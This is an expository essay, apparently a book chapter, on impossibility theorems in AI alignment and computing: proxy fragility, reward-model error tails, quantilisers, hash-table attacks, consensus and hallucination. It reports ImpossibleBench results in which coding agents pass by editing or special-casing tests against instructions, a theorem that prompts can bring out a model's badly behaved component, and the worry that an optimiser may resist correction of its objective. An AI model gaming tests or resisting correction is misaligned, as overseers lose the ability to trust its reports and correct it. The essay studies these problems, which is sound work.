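In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study how accurate a proxy must be to rule out a disaster at the top of its ranking. They first define an optimiser as something that takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a target value function *g* and an amount of optimising power *k*, and returns a new distribution. When *k* = 0, the distribution stays the same. As *k* rises, the expected value of *g* never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, the probability that *g* is within any given margin of its highest value approaches 1.

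They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it eventually reduces the expected value to people to its lowest possible level. This must hold for every optimiser that fits the definition and every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability.

In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
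|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, but a strong enough optimiser with these values will crash the trains.

Suppose developers can guarantee only that the agent disagrees with people on at most a share β of the states. If people don't value all states equally and value none at the full 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. The proof uses a proxy that matches the true values except at the worst state, which it values at 1, as in the table. If β is smaller, the proxy can't disagree with people on any state. A junction with twenty switches has 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, so a proxy that is wrong about just one of them can be catastrophic.

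The threshold is less severe when people regard some states as perfect. If 100,000 states out of a million have the value 1, and people give the others at least two different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 100,001. Otherwise the proxy would still give some perfect state the top score, and an optimiser might choose it. This partly reflects the strict definition of catastrophic, which excludes a proxy that gives the crash and the perfect state the same top score, even though that proxy would be unsafe for running a railway.

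The theorem is also about unlimited optimising power, which may be far more than any real system has. One optimiser that fits the definition weights states much as the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model weighted policies, with *k* in place of λ, and its behaviour changes just as suddenly. If the crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three settings are equally likely, the chance of a crash is about 6% with *k* = 100 and 99.9% with *k* = 200.

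In the continuous version, states are points in a box, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms, and value changes without sudden jumps. Developers sample states from some smooth distribution, and a proxy passes if the share of them on which it misses the true value by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. Roughly, Cross and colleagues construct it by copying the true value function and adding a spike at its lowest point. They can make the spike thin enough that the share of sampled states it affects stays below β.

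But the theorem proves only that the proxies that pass include a bad one, with a spike in exactly the wrong place. Training may be very unlikely to find it. Cross and colleagues stress this themselves, describing the spike as not particularly natural and saying they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, they would need a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They consider giving simpler proxies a higher probability, but the estimate would then depend on the choice of programming language, as it did in the example of inferring what Ana wanted.

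Their third model deals with a more ordinary error, in which the agent cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. Suppose a restaurant's owner values customer satisfaction twice as much as the number of meals, and the squares of the two quantities can add up to at most 100. The best combination is worth 22.4 to her. An agent with the weights reversed chooses one worth 17.9. An agent that cares about almost nothing except meals brings the value down to about 10. No proxy of this kind can do worse when fully optimised, because the agent never wastes anything that would improve either quantity. The general theorem is that the worst case equals the least valuable combination in which no quantity can be improved without giving up some of another, and how bad that is depends on the case.

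### When a few errors are enormous

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a program trained on people's ratings to score answers. They also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error.

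The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Otherwise its tail is light. For example, a probability of 1/*t*³ gives a heavy tail and *e*⁻ᵗ a light one. If training makes the model produce answers with errors above *t* in a fraction 10/*t* of cases, the average score rises by at least 10.

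| Errors above | Share of answers | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, reaching the higher score always takes about 10 nats of divergence, but with the heavy tail, the divergence needed falls towards zero as the errors get larger and the model exploits them less often. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the error has a heavy tail and the true value a light one, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the original model, while its answers are on average no better than the original's.

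They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name sounds worse than what the theorem requires, since the model could end up just as useful as before, but no more so. Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" differently, to mean a crash.

If both tails are light and the error is independent of the true value, optimisation works well, and the true value can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. For example, if the true value *V* and the error *X* follow the same bell curve, *V* accounts for half of any high score on average. The highest-scoring of a million answers then has a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean.

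Independence is doing a lot of work here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but is large only for mediocre answers. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors. (They say that the expected true value tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need slightly less luck, but it still stops improving.)

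They also measured the tails of the scores from two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave both models 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and gave Starling another 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. Pythia's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on the random strings were harder to interpret.

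Because random samples contain few extremes, they also ran a program that searched for high-scoring strings. The best string it found scored only about 2.6 points more than the chat model's average and was extremely unlikely to occur naturally. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 points, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. Picking the best of 1.7 million answers would produce about the same divergence but raise the score far more.

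The measurements cover two fairly small models, and the search examined a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light tails are also not enough to ensure safety. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already reported in 2023 that optimising too much against a small reward model makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are not independent.

Developers could rule out a heavy upper tail by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the objective. A share-trading program with a capped reward would gain nothing from profits beyond the cap, and a floor on its reward would penalise ruin no more than a smaller loss that reached the floor.

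### Optimisers that don't care and opponents that do

Yao's claim that highly capable systems turn every deployment into a worst case is about systems with misaligned objectives.

Suppose a proxy scores a million states of the world correctly, except for 100 random ones that each get a random score between 0 and 1. The best state has a true value of 0.9. The chance that at least one of the wrong scores is above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. A strong optimiser will therefore almost certainly choose a state because of a mistake, even though the proxy is right about 99.99% of states. To this extent Yao is right, and testers who try random states would probably miss the problem.

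But the mistakes were random, so the state the optimiser chooses is worth about as much as an average one. The chance that it is the worst of the million is about one in a million. Someone who knew what people wanted and was determined to thwart them would choose the worst state every time. Yao's conclusion holds for this opponent but not, in general, for an optimiser indifferent to what people want.

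Indifference can still be very dangerous. Most random settings of a large railway junction would probably cause a crash, so an average state may be terrible. An indifferent optimiser will also use up anything people value that it can turn into a higher score, as the content service did with diversity and well-being, and may then do as much damage as an enemy would. By contrast, the cleaning robot still cleaned every room, although its proxy slightly undervalued the kitchen and was hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

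An optimiser and an opponent also respond differently when people fix a mistake. Suppose the park sign doesn't mention cargo bikes, and a delivery company's route planner sends two hundred a day past the playground. When the council bans them, the planner switches to the next fastest route, which is probably an ordinary road. If a neighbour with a grudge against the council had organised the same traffic to annoy it, he would respond to the ban by looking for the next most annoying thing the sign allows. The council may have to close only a few loopholes to deal with the planner, but to deal with the neighbour it has to close every seriously harmful one he can reach.

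An indifferent optimiser can also act like an opponent. If it expects people to change its objective, and this would lower its score on the current one, it has a reason to prevent the change. Cross and colleagues worry that an agent designed to maximise a value function might try to get round people's corrections.

An outside attacker is different, because the system itself may have no bad aim. The joyrider who puts a siren on his car takes advantage of a loyal keeper. He controls only what the keeper sees, and the council can limit how often he tries or ban him from the area. But a thousand attackers who each try a thousand things at random together have a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness. Once one of them publishes it, everyone can use it every time, and a failure rate from ordinary use becomes almost useless for predicting how often the system will fail.

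A worst-case guarantee is therefore much easier to justify against an opponent than against the weather. It still has to cover only what the opponent can do. A keeper needs protection from fake sirens, and perhaps from forged council letters, but not from anything the neighbours physically can't do.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Coding agents provide direct evidence of systems exploiting a proxy. Programmers often check code with automatic tests, which an agent can pass either by solving the problem or by finding a way round the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description of what the code should do. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but a test required 3. In the main experiments, they told the models to follow the description and to stop and explain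 if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by violating the description, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

When one expected answer was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the realistic, multi-file tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems altered the same way. Models that scored higher on the original tasks generally cheated more. However, greater ability doesn't always lead to more cheating, since newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

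Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever it required, or that made every comparison come out equal. A ban on editing tests is itself a specification, and the second group followed its wording while defeating its purpose.

Zhong and colleagues built a conflict between the proxy and the intent into every task, so none of these rates measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. If one real task in a hundred had a faulty test of this kind, and an agent cheated on 76% of those, it would cheat in this way on 0.76% of all tasks. In other tasks, the tests might still be too weak to distinguish a good solution from a bad one.

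Simple changes greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut its rate from 92% to 1%, though another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on 33% of tasks. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, the option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These results are more consistent with a system that takes whatever path seems to count as success than with one set on deceiving its users.

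Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still recognise them. Other language models, used to look for cheating, caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. The experiments cover models from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

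### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Attackers can also exploit the way language models adapt to the text they receive. This flexibility makes the models useful, but it lets a prompt change how they behave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about this for models that meet certain conditions.

They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The bad component has to stay bad whatever the prompt. It also has to be different enough from the good one that each sentence it produces gives, on average, more than β nats of evidence for it. Then for any α above zero, there is a prompt after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as the bad component, to within any margin ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

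(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

This follows from Bayes' theorem, because enough evidence can overcome almost any starting odds. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so if developers make the bad component a thousand times rarer, the length increases by just 6.9/β sentences. Picking the most aligned of *n* answers gives similarly limited help, adding (ln *n*)/β.

Training a model until it almost never misbehaves in ordinary use may give little protection against someone who searches for a prompt that makes it misbehave. A single bad input matters much more here than it did for Yao's finite audits, because many people have a reason to look for it.

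The theorem does not apply to a model with no bad component, and it is hard to tell whether real models have one. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from an actual model, so they experimented on separately trained models as substitutes, and the results were consistent with the theory. They also point out that limiting prompt length could, in theory, protect a well-aligned model.

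The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters and no other safeguards. A company can also check inputs and outputs with a separate system and close the accounts of people who repeatedly attack the model. Those safeguards may have weaknesses too, but the attacker has to get past several at once. The harm from a successful prompt also depends on what the model can do. A rude reply from a shop's chatbot is embarrassing, but the same loss of control could be serious in a system that can move money.

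### Searching less hard

If strong optimisation finds the proxy's mistakes, one remedy is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited amount of optimisation can help, but their theorem doesn't specify how much is safe. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* comes with a more specific guarantee. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example everything a person might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities.

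A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 discards 99% of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes 100 times more likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *D*(*a*) is the original probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) its new probability and *c*(*a*) any cost that is never negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected cost can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/*q*. This bound doesn't require knowing the cost function, and it would hold even if an opponent had chosen that function after seeing the proxy.

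Suppose one in a million ordinary actions causes a disaster with a cost of 1 and the rest cost nothing, so the expected cost of an ordinary action is 0.000001. With *q* = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.0001. Picking the best of a million ordinary actions could raise it to 0.63.

Using a quantiliser also avoids the problem with heavy tails. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, training made some answers ten million times more likely with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could have made them at most 100 times more likely. It limits the increase in each answer's probability, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms of these increases, so a very rare answer can become vastly more likely while adding little to the divergence.

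A quantiliser gives up the best actions along with the most dangerous ones. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages about 4.9. This loss is reasonable if 2.7 is enough for the task. But if only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will almost never find such a plan.

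The guarantee also depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If one in a thousand of them is disastrous, the bound with *q* = 0.01 is 10%. An attacker who can change the situation so that ordinary actions become dangerous raises the bound.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Small risks add up over many independent decisions, and the risk can be far greater if the decisions are steps in a single plan. If each of ten steps is 100 times more likely than usual, the whole sequence can be 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times more likely. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then needs to know how likely people are to choose each plan.

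Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the proxy can leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose people do A half the time, with a hidden benefit of 1,000, and B half the time, with a hidden harm of 1,000. On average, the benefit and harm cancel out. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 that ranks B higher will always do B. The bound still holds for the harm alone, which doubles from an average of 500 to 1,000, but a designer who knew only that ordinary behaviour did no net harm would have no warning. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

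His experiments had mixed results. He gave agents misleading proxies in three simple simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and training fully on it made the robot fall over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of examples may partly explain the pinball result, since he had 380 recorded games, and the top 1% of those is about four.

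Building a quantiliser for a capable modern system is harder still. A designer can approximate one by drawing 1,000 actions from a model of ordinary behaviour, ranking them by the proxy and choosing one of the top ten at random. For a long project, though, each sample would have to be a complete plan, and the designer would need good reason to believe that the model's plans are about as safe as a person's. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of making AI systems risk-averse calls quantilisers a cool idea but says how to train one is still an open problem.

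## Three impossibility results from computing and how they fared in practice

Computer scientists worked around impossibility theorems for decades before anyone applied them to alignment. When a theorem has a long enough history, we can check what the claim "every specification fails somewhere" leaves out: whether anyone reached a world where the specification failed, how much harm this did them, and whether they could correct it in time.

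### Hash tables and chosen inputs

A *hash table* stores items so that a program can find them quickly. A *hash function* turns each item, such as a name or a web address, into a number that determines which of many buckets the item goes into. To find the item again, the program recalculates the number and searches only that bucket.

No fixed hash function works well for every set of items. There are far more possible items than buckets, so the function must assign a huge number of them to the same bucket. A program that receives only those items has to search one long list. Adding *n* of them and checking each for duplicates takes up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 items.

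Programmers knew this but still used hash tables. If each item is equally likely to land in any of *b* buckets, the chance that *n* items all land in the same bucket is (1/*b*)ⁿ⁻¹. For ten items and 1,000 buckets, that is 10⁻²⁷.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who knows the hash function can work out in advance which items collide, instead of relying on chance. The attacker must also be able to supply enough of those items to matter. Crosby and Wallach tried this on two versions of the programming language Perl with different hash functions. They prepared about 90,000 short strings to collide in each version, then timed both versions on both sets.

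| | Perl 5.6.1 | Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings chosen against 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Strings chosen against 5.8.0 | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

Strings that made one version of the function run for almost two hours were harmless to the other, so the two versions, like the park signs, failed in different cases.

The damage depended on the program. Bro, which monitors a network for intruders, normally handled about 1,200 packets of data a second on the test machine, but only 24 a second under attack. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, Crosby and Wallach made it miss 71% of the traffic, so a second attack could have gone unnoticed. Squid, which keeps copies of web pages, took 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to load about 143,000 addresses, only a nuisance. Crosby and Wallach also looked at a server that finds the addresses of websites. Its hash function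 had failure worlds too, but its author had limited the loss by making it stop searching any bucket after 100 entries and treat the item as missing.

Some programs were safe only because attackers couldn't reach a world in which the program failed. Because of the format of internet addresses, Crosby and Wallach had only 65,536 packets that would collide in the part of Bro they attacked. That was enough to attack Bro, but might not have been enough to attack another program. They warned that the longer addresses of the next internet protocol would give attackers much more freedom, so a program could become vulnerable even if its code stayed the same.

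### Drawing the function at random

Carter and Wegman had already introduced the remedy, *universal hashing*, in 1979. The program draws its hash function at random from a large family when it starts. For any two different items, the chance that the drawn function gives them the same number must be below some small ε.

For example, suppose each item is a pair of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) from 0 to 6. The hash is the remainder when *ax* + *by* is divided by 7, where *a* and *b* are drawn at random from the same range. The items (1, 2) and (3, 5) collide if and only if 2*a* + 3*b* is a multiple of 7. For each *a*, exactly one *b* makes this true, so 7 of the 49 possible functions make these items collide. The same holds for any other two items, so ε only needs to be slightly above 1/7.

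Real programs use much larger numbers. If every pair has a one in 100,000 chance of colliding, any 90,000 items will produce about 40,000 colliding pairs on average, instead of 4 billion.

Every function in the family still has items that would overload it. But the attacker now has to choose the items without knowing which function the program drew, and any particular choice overloads very few of the functions. If the attacker finds out which function it is, the guarantee no longer applies.

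Textbooks already recommended universal hashing where someone might choose the inputs maliciously, but Crosby and Wallach noted that programmers usually didn't follow this advice. Some worried about speed. In a test with too much data to fit in the processor's fast memory, a universal function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a very crude one. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a section of a guide to secure programming, now warns developers about malicious inputs. It lists Quicksort among the methods an attacker can slow down, although Yao had used it as his example of a method whose bad cases people can happily ignore.

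So the second premise, that the system will reach a failure world, was false for hash tables while inputs arrived by chance. It became true once someone had a reason to look for bad inputs. Whether the third and fourth premises held depended on how the program using the table worked.

The council could use the same remedy by drawing one of its three original signs at random each morning. A neighbour who had to choose his vehicle the night before could then make the sign fail only one day in three. This works because the signs fail on different vehicles. If developers train ten reward models on the same people's ratings, all ten may miss the same thing, in which case drawing one at random won't help. Carter and Wegman proved that bad functions are rare for any given pair of items, but nobody has a comparable proof for learned specifications. People also agree on what a hash table is supposed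 to do, and even an overloaded one normally gives the right answer, though very slowly.

### Computers that have to agree

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts on several computers. When a payment arrives, the computers must either all record it or all discard it. This is an example of the *consensus problem*. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Rochester, lists three requirements: every working computer must decide, they must all decide the same way, and some working computer must have proposed the value they choose.

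*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and one machine may crash. This holds even if the network never loses or garbles a message and only one machine has to decide eventually. The machines have no shared clock, so they can't tell whether a silent machine has crashed or is just slow.

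A state is *undecided* if the machines could still reach either outcome, 0 or 1, depending on what happens next. The first half of the proof shows that some starting state is undecided. Suppose instead that the initial votes always settled the outcome. Both outcomes must be possible, so some set of votes leads to 0 and another leads to 1. If we change votes one at a time to turn the first set into the second, at some point a single machine's vote flips the outcome. Suppose that machine crashes before it does anything. The others can't detect which vote it had, so they must decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that its vote changes the outcome.

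The second half shows that the system can stay undecided. Fischer and colleagues prove that from any undecided state, the network can deliver the message that has been waiting longest, perhaps after some others, and leave the system still undecided. If this were impossible, there would be a state where delivering that message immediately settled the outcome one way and delivering another message first settled it the other way.

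If the two messages are for different machines, the system reaches the same state whichever arrives first, so their order can't change the outcome. If they are for the same machine, the other machines must be able to decide without it, in case it has crashed. But if it is only slow and later resumes, the order in which it receives the messages would have to determine an outcome the others have already decided, which is also impossible.

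Repeating this step forever produces a run in which every message arrives and no machine crashes, but no machine ever decides. The protocol fails in this run because it has to allow for the possibility of a crash.

That world is very strange, because the delays have to keep the machines balanced between the two outcomes at every step, and an ordinary network has no tendency to do this. The failure is also fairly mild, since a well-designed protocol never lets two machines decide differently and at worst leaves them waiting. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They called for more realistic timing assumptions and less strict requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

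They also showed that the impossibility depends on the set of possible worlds. If machines can be dead at the start but never crash later, and more than half are working, a protocol exists that always reaches a decision.

### Coins and deadlines

Michael Ben-Or had already published a randomized protocol in 1983. When the votes are split, machines toss coins to choose their next vote, and after enough rounds the coins happen to produce a clear majority. If five machines each toss a coin, the chance that all five match is 1 in 16. The chance that this never happens in 100 rounds is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. An endless run of failures is still possible, but its probability is zero.

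Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer took a different approach in 1988, called *partial synchrony*. They allowed message delays of any length at first but assumed that, after some unknown time, delays stay within a limit. Suppose each machine waits one second for a reply before trying again, and doubles the wait after each failure. If replies eventually arrive within ten seconds, four doublings are enough. Before then the machines may make no progress, but a properly designed protocol prevents them from reaching conflicting decisions.

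This works well when delays have ordinary causes, such as a broken cable or a busy machine, but it can fail when somebody causes them deliberately. In 2016, Andrew Miller and colleagues published the HoneyBadgerBFT protocol, together with an attack on PBFT, a widely used protocol that relies on timing. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) reports their argument that a hostile network could stop PBFT from making any progress. PBFT depends on a leader, which the other machines replace if it takes too long. An attacker who controls the network can delay each leader's messages until the other machines replace it, and then do the same to the next one.

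HoneyBadgerBFT has no leader and no deadlines. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), it never allows conflicting decisions, and its random choices make progress very likely even on a network with no limit on delays, as long as the attacker controls fewer than a third of the machines. But it needs more cryptography, as *A Survey of Distributed Consensus Protocols for Blockchain Networks* (2019) points out. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) reports another argument for the protocol, that deadlines are hard to set well when a network can be slow for unpredictable periods.

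Designers of newer protocols often assume a hostile network from the start. *Falcon* (2025), for example, assumes that an attacker can delay and reorder messages but that every message eventually arrives. Leader-based protocols have not disappeared, and *Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols* (2026) is about switching between them and leaderless ones.

The consensus theorem is still true. Ben-Or used a protocol outside the class it covers, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer excluded some of the worlds it allows. A stalled system usually recovers once the delays end, so the fourth premise, that nobody can correct the failure in time, is often false too. The premise does hold if an attacker can keep the delays going for as long as the decision matters.

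Developers can treat a theorem about alignment the same way, by asking which of its assumptions they can do without. But the machines in a consensus protocol can usually wait safely, whereas waiting was dangerous for the Waymo car on the freeway. A bank can also state exactly what it means for its computers to agree, but the council can't specify everything it wants from its park that precisely.

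### A world that contradicts every model

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they make false statements fluently and confidently. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate this.

They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and count any other answer as a hallucination. They then consider any list of models that a computer could generate, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The list of all programs that finish within a polynomial time limit includes every existing language model. Like Yao, they use diagonalisation, choosing the "correct" answer to question *i* so that it differs from the answers given by models 0 to *i*. The table shows those models' answers in bold.

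| Question | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | "Correct" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. What is the capital of France? | **Paris** | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
| 1. What is 2 + 2? | **4** | **4** | 5 | 7 |
| 2. Is a shark a fish? | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** | Sometimes |

Model 0 is wrong about every question, model 1 is wrong about every question from question 1 onwards, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions. This is a stronger result than the pessimist's claim about park signs, because a single world defeats every model on the list. A computer can work out all the "correct" answers in this world, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right. Xu and colleagues prove that any model, on the list or not, has some world like this, where the answers are computable but the model gets infinitely many of them wrong.

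The proof is valid, but in the world it constructs, the capital of France depends on what language models say it is. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but that doesn't follow. They have shown that the truth could be something the models would get wrong, and the actual truth may be different.

They also give examples that don't need a contrary world. A model with limited time can't list every 50-letter string made from *a* and *b*, because there are about 10¹⁵. No person can either, and the sensible response is to refuse.

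They acknowledge other limits. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the general theorem doesn't apply to models that get extra information from search engines or databases. Their framework also reveals little about how likely errors are. Even so, they conclude as a direct corollary that language models can't be used automatically for safety-critical decisions without outside aids. But an aircraft's control program would also fail in a world constructed to contradict it, and people rightly judge it by how it behaves in actual flight.

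### Infinitely many errors, very rarely

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose people ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. All the questions from number 20 onwards then come up only about once in a million times. If model 20 on the list is right about the first twenty questions, it will be wrong on infinitely many others, but people will almost never ask one of them. The theorem also holds for model 0, which will be wrong every time.

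Suzuki and colleagues go on to prove that, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask, some training method can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes. There are three conditions:

- The answers in the training data must be correct.
- The training questions must come independently from the same distribution as the questions people will ask later.
- There must be enough of them.

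The method is simply to memorise every question and answer. When the program meets a question it has not seen, it returns nothing.

The amount of data needed can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion strings of ten characters, and most questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about language or the truth. They say that real models don't need that much data because real language has patterns they can exploit, as the replies to the no-free-lunch theorems also pointed out.

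This is a good answer to the claim that infinitely many errors must be a practical problem. But it is no reason to think that any existing model errs rarely, since nobody could build the memoriser for ordinary questions. Suzuki and colleagues conclude only that hallucinations that cause trouble are due to the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument. They add that how small a probability must be to count as negligible depends on the use.

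The second condition is the most doubtful. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that developers can largely control hallucination when future questions resemble the training data, but argues that in an open world they may not. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning because it always has been, until the day it is slaughtered. He also rejects the diagonal proof, partly because real inputs have limited length, so no model can make infinitely many different errors.

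His own conclusion is also too strong. He shows that past experience can't guarantee correct answers in future and infers that errors are inevitable, but it follows only that they are possible. Some errors are very likely over a great many unfamiliar questions, but how many depends on how unfamiliar the questions are.

### What it costs to say "I don't know"

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Bowen Xu objects that a model that declined to answer every question outside its training data would be of little use. If someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to double 1.

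*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses classical results to show that even an ideal program can face a limit. Suppose a program must always reply Yes, No or "I don't know" to statements of arithmetic. It must answer Yes to every statement that the axioms prove and No to every statement that they disprove, but it may decline to answer the rest. No program can meet these requirements if the axioms are consistent and rich enough for Gödel's theorem to apply.

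The reason is that a logician can construct a statement *G* which, according to the axioms, holds exactly when the program does not answer Yes to *G*. If the program answers Yes, the logician can prove that it does by tracing its steps, and so disprove *G*, which means the program should have answered No. If it answers No or "I don't know", the logician can prove that too, and so prove *G*, which means the program should have answered Yes.

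A program that may run for ever can do better by searching through all possible proofs and stopping when it proves or disproves the statement. If the axioms don't settle the statement, it will search for ever, as the machines in the consensus problem may wait for ever to avoid a wrong answer.

Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case theorem, not an estimate of how often real models err. The theorem also doesn't cover every subject. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, some program answers every question correctly. But Xu and colleagues list this arithmetic among the problems that take too long, because the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the question. So we can't judge how much trouble a task will cause in practice only from whether it is possible in principle.

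### Errors with more ordinary causes

The impossibility claim reappears in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), which presents it as one of several limits that larger models can't overcome. The paper's printed proof that every model errs infinitely often doesn't work. It chooses which model to contradict on question *k* by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this flaw.

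Mohsin and colleagues also point out that some facts, such as the dates of obscure events, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts and must memorise them. If the training data mention such a date once or not at all, the model may well guess. This seems closer to the errors people actually see.

Imamura cites an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that common tests reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and the model does better to abstain. The first test is a proxy that departs from its designers' intent, and they can correct it. They may meet resistance, because many users in experiments Imamura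 mentions preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

False statements by language models are fairly common and can be expensive. Xu and colleagues mention an airline that was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. So the second premise holds for hallucination, and sometimes the third does too. But the chatbot made an ordinary mistake about the airline's rules, which the airline could have prevented by having it look them up. The proof relies on a different situation, a world where the truth contradicts every model. People who cite the theorem to explain cases like the airline's are confusing common mistakes with the failure it proves inevitable.

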